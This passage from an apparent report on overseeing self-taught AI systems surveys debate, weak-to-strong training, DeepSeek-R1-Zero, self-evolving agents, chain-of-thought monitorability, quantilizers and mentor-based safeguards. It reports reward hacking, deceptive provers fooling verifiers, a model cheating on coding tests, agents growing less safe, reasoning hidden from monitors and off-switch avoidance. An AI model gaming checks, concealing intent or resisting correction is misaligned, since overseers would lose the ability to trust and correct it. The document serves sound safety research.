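The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and his co-authors consider repairs normal in research mathematics, but the withdrawals show how one mistake can spread when a system builds new results on its own earlier ones.

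Experts had not checked all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate of 0.4%. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean and number theory at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean had not verified, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

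The results with Lean proofs also needed checking. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release but said its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

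Some of the papers were very hard to read. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague who tried to read one about a favourite problem of his. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". A Lean proof could still show that such a result is true, but mathematicians would learn little from it.

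Lean also can't establish a theorem's significance. Later in October, OpenAI claimed results in Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and described part of the work as a completion of the Standard Model. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction contains no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. It says outside assessments mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims about one part of the work. If the objection is right, OpenAI's description would be inaccurate even if the proof is valid.

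The model behind the 722 manuscripts had learned from human data. It wrote in the style of human mathematicians and used their results. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reported one count of 120 citations of the Kyoto mathematician Osamu Fujino across 37 papers. Scientific American reported a similar reliance in the August collection, where experts said two of the most exciting results used recent human ideas without properly citing them. The October release shows that a machine can produce mathematics faster than people can check it, but not that it could do so without first learning from people.

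### How many false claims get through

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had failed on roughly 3,600. If it wrongly counted 1% of those failures as successes, about 36 of its 372 claimed results would be false, or nearly 10%.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. A check passes 99% of the true claims and catches 80% of the false ones. The check therefore accepts 891 true claims and 20 false ones, so about 2.2% of the accepted claims are false.

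Now suppose developers use the check as a reward, and the system learns to make false claims that get past it. If the check catches only 20% of false claims, it accepts 80 of them along with the 891 true ones, and about 8.2% of accepted claims are false. The share of claims that pass also rises from 91% to 97%, so developers who watched only that figure would think the system had improved.

The problem is worse for difficult questions, where more of the system's claims may be false before checking. If half are false, then even with the original check, about 17% of the accepted claims are false. People can measure these rates only if they have another way to find out which claims are true.

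Training should not weaken Lean's check on the logic of a proof unless the system finds a bug in Lean, but it could weaken people's check on whether the formal statement means what they intended. Where judgement is the only check, the share of wrong answers caught depends entirely on how well the judge resists persuasion.

### Debate

Researchers have proposed several ways for a weaker judge to check a stronger system. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers. A judge picks the winner, which is rewarded at the other's expense, so each system benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

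The judge can settle a debate without following the whole argument. Suppose one debater defends a calculation with 1,024 steps. The other asks for the result at the halfway point and says which half contains the mistake. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

Debate fails if the honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making arguments so complicated that neither side can locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that small errors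 in those estimates do not change the final answer, which may be false for a long chain of delicate reasoning.

Experiments with language models have given encouraging results when the debaters have more information than the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from it, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges that were language models did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

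Those judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the text. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied differences in ability instead. They had language models play four oversight games, including debate, and used the results to estimate how often a chain of weaker models could successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games, and it fell further for stronger systems.

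The models in both studies had learned from human text, so the debaters and judges shared a language and many concepts. If an AI that taught itself to design chips relied on a concept no engineer has, it would need to teach that concept to the judge or argue from ideas she already knew. Arguing from familiar ideas might leave out the real reason for its design.

### Weak-to-strong training

*Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker supervisor's answers to train a stronger system. Researchers hope the stronger system will learn the task itself instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the stronger system would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered half of the gap.

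Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically came close to the performance of GPT-3.5, which is much stronger than the model that had supplied the answers. GPT-4 had already learned much of what the tasks meant by training on human text, so the weaker model's answers did not have to teach it that.

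A 2025 paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, goes further by removing the supervisor. Its method searches for a set of answers that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. But it failed on a preference the researchers had invented, for poems that mention the sun, because the model had no way to pick out that preference from many others.

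This makes weak-to-strong training look least reliable for self-taught systems. A system that already has a concept of truth may need only a hint to use it. If a system lacks that concept, the supervisor's examples could fit several concepts equally well, the same difficulty that arises in eliciting latent knowledge.

### Prover–verifier games

A *prover–verifier game* trains a strong system to write solutions that a weaker one can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to school mathematics problems. The prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a sneaky one. The verifier, a smaller language model, was trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Repeated rounds of this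 training made the verifier harder to fool.

The researchers also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but were fooled more often by the sneaky prover's.

The researchers could train the verifier only because they already knew the correct answers. For claims beyond human knowledge, they would need an automatic check or would have to hope that a verifier trained on easier problems also worked on harder ones.

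The prover and verifier had learned human language before the game started. A self-taught pair could develop a private way of communicating, much as the cooking agents developed habits that confused human partners. The verifier might then become very accurate even if the solutions became no easier for people to understand. Developers could require the pair to communicate in a fixed language such as Lean, but someone would still have to translate the claim into that language.

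## Language models that train on their own experience

No one has yet published tests of a general AI system that learned without human examples. The nearest evidence comes from language models that first learned from human text and then, like AlphaZero, learned from their own scored attempts, with few or no further human examples. Unlike AlphaZero, these models can use a web browser, talk about people and receive requests to do harm, so researchers can test how safely they behave.

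Experiments on these models can measure whether reward training weakens habits learned from people, but not how a system would behave if it had never had those habits.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually then train such a model to imitate examples of good answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, which produced a model they called DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

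The model received questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and had to write out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. The team used *verifiable rewards*, which are rewards computed by automatic checks. For the accuracy reward, a program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran the model's code against tests. The other reward was for putting the chain of thought between the right markers. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that models exploit them in long training.

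For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

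During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the team sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to write much longer chains of thought, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

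The model trained without worked solutions at this stage, but its pretraining data contained many. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

The training did little to keep the model near its starting point. The penalty for moving away from the reference model had a coefficient β of only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, this makes 26 rounds, similar to the repeated rounds that dilute the human prior in the KL formula.

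### Language mixing and its repair

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The base model had learned mostly from text in these two languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the model reasoned in.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook met a related problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They trained dialogue agents on human negotiations over how to divide a set of objects, then had the agents bargain with each other for reward. When both agents kept learning, their language drifted from normal English. Like the cooking agents, they could settle on their own conventions. The team prevented this by keeping one agent fixed and mixing in more training on human dialogues.

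DeepSeek also went back to human examples. To build its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team took four steps:

1. It selected chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Zero that were readable and led to correct answers. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate thousands of these examples.
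2. The model went through reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.
3. It learned to imitate about 800,000 further examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples, from which the team had removed mixed languages and long paragraphs.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

The table gives scores in per cent.

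| Test | R1-Zero | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Training the model to imitate the rewritten reasoning lowered its score by 19 points on the AIME and 30 on the Chinese olympiad. The team attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The final model recovered fully on the AIME, but it stayed nine points below DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the olympiad and four below it on the science questions. Several things changed between the two models, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of making the reasoning readable. When the team tested the language reward separately, it found that the reward slightly reduced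 performance.

Readable reasoning can also look more trustworthy than it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 often writes "I" because the team thought users would find this more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They say the style mostly reflects their design choices and does not mean that the model thinks like a person.

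### Absolute Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero still depended on people for its questions and the correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained model that invents its own programming tasks and gets the answers from a code executor, which runs the programs. The team supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and says the model could have started without it.

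Every task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add one. In a *deduction* task, the model gets the program and the input 3, and must predict the output, 7. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output 7, and must find an input that produces it. In an *induction* task, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on examples it wasn't given.

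A deduction task goes through the following steps:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program, with an input.
2. The executor runs the program twice. It rejects the task if the program fails, uses software packages that could damage the system, or gives two different outputs.
3. The executor's output becomes the correct answer.
4. The same model tries to solve the task several times without seeing that answer.
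5. The executor checks each attempt, and correct ones earn a reward of 1.
6. The model also earns a reward for having proposed the task. If s is the share of attempts that succeeded, this reward is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.
7. Training updates the model on both roles, and the task joins the store of examples for later rounds.

A proposed task receives a reward of 0.875 if one attempt in eight succeeds, and 0.5 if four succeed. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the model can only just solve, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. As a result, the model keeps moving its own training towards the hardest tasks it can solve, and no person chooses what it practises.

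The method raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on questions selected by people. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The average gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

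The "zero data" in the paper's title does not count the data used in pretraining, which had already taught these models a great deal about code. In one experiment, the team trained a model to solve tasks but not to propose them, so it proposed them using the ability it already had. Its average score was only 1.4 points lower than with the full method.

Pretraining also affects which tasks a model generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several language models generate 1,000 queries each without any examples. The models produced markedly different ranges of queries, which the researchers attribute to differences in pretraining. A model that sets its own tasks may therefore still reflect what interested the people who wrote its training text.

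### How much one disturbing sentence can show

Zhao, Wu and their co-authors also applied the method to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one chain of thought, the resulting model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several instances of worrying reasoning, and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

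The sentence shows that a model can produce hostile-sounding text while it trains on harmless programming tasks, but it is very weak evidence that the training made the model hostile. Human fiction contains plenty of similar sentences, and the original Llama model might have written them just as often. Each training step used 384 responses, so 200 steps would use about 77,000. If the original model wrote something similar once in 20,000 responses, about four examples would appear over those steps without any effect from training.

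In a proper test, researchers would give the model the same tasks before and after training. Raters who didn't know which version had produced each output would count the worrying passages. Researchers would also need to check whether these passages accompanied any change in the model's behavior.

The reward depended on the answer and its format, so training did not directly encourage or discourage the sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest that unsafe reasoning could grow stronger over repeated rounds of self-play, but their example is the same sentence from the Llama model, and they do not measure whether this happens.

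### Safety losses from harmless experience

Researchers have measured safety more carefully in agents that learn by keeping notes. After each task, the agent writes down what it can learn from the attempt. When it gets a similar task, it retrieves the relevant notes and adds them to its instructions. The language model's parameters never change.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such agents built on seven language models. The agents collected notes from harmless tasks only, either on realistic copies of websites or in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and recorded how often they behaved unsafely. The table shows the results for four of the models, with and without a fixed set of notes.

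| Model | Harmful browser tasks (BrowserART) | Risky web situations (Agent-SafetyBench) | Harmful household tasks (SafeAgentBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 57% → 64% | 21% → 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 35% → 38% | 30% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 40% → 43% | 25% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 57% → 58% | 16% → 21% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, and chance is a poor explanation for 21 increases out of 21. Some of the individual changes are small enough that they could be chance, such as Claude's increase on BrowserART, which amounts to six of 100 tasks.

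When GPT-4o collected notes as it worked, its rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. The content of the notes seems to be responsible, because the rate was only 38% when the notes were replaced with extra instructions of the same length.

The notes that agents retrieve mostly describe how to complete tasks. Advice on lighting a stove can help an agent cook dinner or start a fire, but it does not explain when to refuse. Agents that retrieved more notes at a time behaved less safely, although each note was harmless on its own.

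Some failures may have occurred because an agent had become more competent rather than less cautious. Annotators examined the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some of them, the notes had mainly corrected formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from completing the task. This explained 39% of Claude's cases in the household test, but only 5% of GPT-4o's in the browser test.

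The evidence that safety keeps getting worse over time is weaker. In the longest experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Its rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The change is small, however, and with 657 test cases each measurement has a standard error of about two percentage points. The experiment also covers only one model.

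Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also let agents collect notes from 50 harmful tasks. The agents became less safe when the notes described tasks they had carried out. Notes on refusals made them safer, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much.

People can read notes and delete the bad ones, but changes to a network's parameters are much harder to inspect or undo one at a time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues studied both kinds of change, as well as agents that make their own tools or redesign their own workflows. They found that *misevolution*, their term for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, was widespread, even in agents built on leading models. Some agents became less safe as their memories accumulated, and others introduced security flaws through the tools they made.

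### Lost refusals and new aims

An agent can become more dangerous because it stops refusing harmful requests, such as a request to start a fire. It can also learn to pursue something harmful itself, and might then do damage when someone has only asked it to tidy the kitchen.

The browser and household tests mainly measure the first problem, because the harm is part of the request. GPT-4o's rise from 37% to 50% shows that the agent complied with more harmful requests, but not that it had a goal of causing harm. The underlying model had not changed, and the agent's notes contained only advice on ordinary tasks.

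One of Shao and colleagues' examples is closer to the second problem. A customer service agent remembers that refunds led to good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked for one. The agent has learned to pursue ratings at the company's expense, though it has no hostile aim. No one asked GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat on METR's coding tasks either, although METR did not establish why it did.

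Language models learn to refuse from training that developers add after pretraining, often with human examples. A self-taught system would not have had this training, so the measured losses in refusal don't predict how it would behave. They do suggest that if developers taught it to refuse, further practice at completing tasks might make it less likely to do so. Shortcuts like the unrequested refunds are more directly relevant to self-taught systems, because an agent can learn them from its score alone.

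Such shortcuts are more likely when no automatic check exists and another language model has to judge the answers. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples designed to reveal whether they favoured an answer for its length, formatting or tone. Without written criteria, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, no better than guessing between two answers. Written criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%, so even the best judge would still reward the wrong answer about one time in six.

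Some methods use no judge and instead reward whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, training makes that answer more common, so the model becomes more consistent but not more accurate.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Developers have a better chance of catching a shortcut if the model writes about it first. *Monitorability* is how well a person or another AI system can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and many other researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes argued that such monitoring is a valuable but fragile safeguard. On hard problems, a model may need to write down intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication, and developers can then inspect some of its reasoning.

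They also explained how this visibility could disappear. Training that rewards only the final result does not require the reasoning to stay readable, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language mixing shows. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in internal activations instead of text. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to keep its bad intentions out of the text.

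This last danger makes it hard to decide whether to train the chain of thought. When DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for helpfulness, it scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored the reasoning as well. That could teach a model to stop planning harmful actions, or only to stop writing about them. Yu and colleagues propose going further by correcting individual reasoning steps that appear unsafe. This might prevent a harmful line of thought from developing, but it would subject the text that monitors rely on to more training pressure.

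In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The fall alone does not show which part of the model's training caused it. A system that had never learned from human text would start without a language people could read, so its developers would have to teach it one before they could monitor it by reading its reasoning.

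## Safeguards that bring human guidance back in

Teaching a self-taught system a human language would restore a little of the human guidance that its training left out. Researchers have proposed more direct methods, in which a system would stay close to what people do, ask someone when it is unsure, learn what people want, or start with humanlike motives. All of these need something from people, and several limit what the system can discover.

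### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *quantilizer* for cases where a reward leaves out something people care about. It starts from a base policy, such as the range of things a person might do in a given situation.

1. It ranks the possible actions by expected reward.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the list until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
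3. It picks one of these at random, in the base policy's proportions.

Suppose the clerks who handle a company's complaints choose between four replies, and the reward counts closed complaints.

| Reply | Reward | Clerks | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the rules | 3 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apologise | 5 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
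| Give a refund | 8 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Wear the customer down | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, however wrong the reward is. If people cause some disaster once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes Taylor's proof that designers who know only a limit on the base policy's expected loss can't do better than a quantilizer.

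The bound isn't useful without knowing the base policy's rate of harm. Accident records can supply an estimate for human workers, but a self-taught base policy has no such record, so a limit of 100 times its risk can't be calculated.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. If a quantilizer with q at 0.1 makes a new choice each day, it can make a particular ten-day sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, states that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to these settings but must assume a form of independence between costs.

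*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. The quantilizers imitated the human-controlled runs that scored best on the faulty reward. In one task, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks, but in two of them they did somewhat worse than a system that imitated all the human runs.

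The clearest success was a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of runs in the hopping task. It had only about 38 of 3,835 runs to learn from, so a small q can require a lot of human data. Carey also shows that the theoretical guarantee holds if the reward mostly overrates actions, but that pure imitation or pure maximisation offers a better guarantee if the reward underrates them.

### When the human policy is only a model

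Developers usually have no direct access to a human policy, so they train a network to imitate one and keep the agent close to that network. The KL penalty on language models works this way. A quantilizer also stays close to its base policy, with a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 for q = 0.01.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping an agent close to a model that imitates a person may not keep the agent close to that person. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes this action has a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the imitator. Its divergence from the person is infinite, because the formula divides by the person's probability of taking the action, which is zero.

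Their main theorem applies this to an ideal imitator, which gives weight to every computer program that might describe the person, and more weight to shorter programs. For each program that describes an ordinary person, a longer one describes somebody who acts the same way until some new event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event fit both programs equally well, so if the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ · ln 2, however long it runs.

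If Δ were 1,000, for example, the switch would require a total divergence of about 693. An agent allowed a divergence of 0.01 per action would reach that total allowance after 69,300 actions. A small allowance per action can therefore permit a complete change of behaviour over many actions.

More human data helps surprisingly little. The agent has to wait for an event that has never happened before, and such events become more complex as the data grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

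The team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model first trained on human text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. The original Mixtral model wrote those replies and also served as the base policy. Over each conversation, the agent could diverge from that base policy by a total of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence.

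The 20-nat agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these empty exchanges into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Later empty replies added little because the base model predicted that the pattern would continue. The 10-nat agent did this less consistently. In comparisons of conversations, another language model preferred the original model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

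A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from that of the base model. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem's argument requires behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The theory's ideal imitator is also far from any real network. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly tight limit can fail in practice.

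Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent kept close to a policy trained on human play, did not have this problem, but its reward was the game's score, which measured what its designers wanted.

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and an agent held to any finite KL limit from the imitator can't take it. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Designers can make it as likely as they choose that the set contains the true model. If it does, the agent is guaranteed to be at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator.

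Nobody can run this imitator exactly, and no good approximation exists yet. Cohen and colleagues accept that tying a system to human behaviour limits its ability, and they describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

### Asking a mentor

A system that can ask for help does not need human examples of every situation in advance. It can consult or hand control to a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can warn it of traps.

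*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why some outside help is necessary. In one environment, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't initially know which environment it is in cannot be sure of doing well in both.

In Kosoy's method, the agent either acts or delegates the decision to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The agent picks one according to its current beliefs and works out the best action under it. If the advisor might also take that action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates. Since the advisor never enters traps, an action that passes this test is safe as long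 as the true hypothesis is still on the list.

The advisor only has to avoid traps and have at least some small probability, ε, of taking the best action in each situation. The agent can then learn to do better than its advisor by consistently taking good actions that the advisor takes only occasionally.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks as it plans further ahead. With a planning horizon of h steps, the loss falls in proportion to h^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows in proportion to h^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore cuts the bound on the loss to a tenth and allows ten times as many delegations.

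The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, far fewer than an agent in the real world would need, that factor is 1,000. If we ignore the theorem's unspecified constant, the horizon would then have to exceed a trillion steps before the bound ruled anything out.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each decision as having some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplies these chances to get the agent's overall chance. Its first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks too rarely never gets advice about most groups and has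 to guess.

To get a positive result, they assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice about one situation works nearly as well in a similar one. In their notation, μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's choice there. The assumption is that for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

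for some constant L. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class has to be simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes.

Under these assumptions, the agent mostly follows its learned policy, but it asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. As the number of steps grows, both its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero.

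In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this work from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. Their agent cannot start over and may never see the same situation twice, yet its average reward approaches the mentor's. They think this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well in such an environment while becoming self-sufficient.

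How often these agents ask depends on n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The table applies the growth rates in the two papers to a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Features, n | Requests under the 2024 method | Requests under the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 970,000 | 930,000 |

A robot's camera image has far more than 100 features, although a good summary of it might need fewer. The guarantee on risk also weakens. With ten features, the 2024 method's corresponding term for extra risk is still 0.52 after a million steps. The results prove that self-sufficiency is possible in principle, but they don't guarantee it within a useful time.

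A self-taught agent may also fail to notice that it needs help. It has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of the situation. An agent that judged similarity as badly as KataGo judged the danger to its ring of stones would carry on without asking for help.

The mentor has to know a safe action too. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot usually will, but an engineer may not know which of two unfamiliar chip designs is safe to build. Plaut and his co-authors think it may be better to avoid a dangerous application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

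### Assistance games

An agent can learn from a mentor what to do without learning why the mentor wants it done. In an *assistance game*, the system's objective is to satisfy a person's goal, which the person knows but the system doesn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. The system starts with a probability for each goal the person might have, then updates those probabilities based on the person's behaviour.

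The cook who dislikes onions, from the Overcooked experiments, shows how this could work. Suppose an agent begins 90% sure that its partner wants onion soup and 10% sure that she wants tomato soup. It expects someone who wants tomato soup to pick up a tomato nine times in ten, and someone who wants onion soup to do so by mistake one time in ten. When she picks up a tomato, the two goals become equally likely. If she then picks up another, the probability that she wants tomato soup rises to 90%, so her behaviour has corrected the agent without anyone rewriting its reward.

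Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot is about to throw away some papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if she wants them gone and −20 if she doesn't, while keeping them is worth 0. If the robot is 80% sure she wants them gone, acting at once has an expected value of 4. Letting her decide has an expected value of 8, because she will stop the robot whenever it is wrong. The same calculation can give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

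This reason to ask weakens as the robot becomes more certain. At 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9, so the robot would act without asking if the question wasted even 0.5 worth of the owner's time. That is sensible if the robot is right, but a robot that has become certain of the wrong goal will no longer ask the person who could correct it.

A system can become wrongly certain about a person's goals because behaviour alone doesn't reveal them. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. The system therefore needs a theory of how people make choices and mistakes, which its designers must supply or it must learn.

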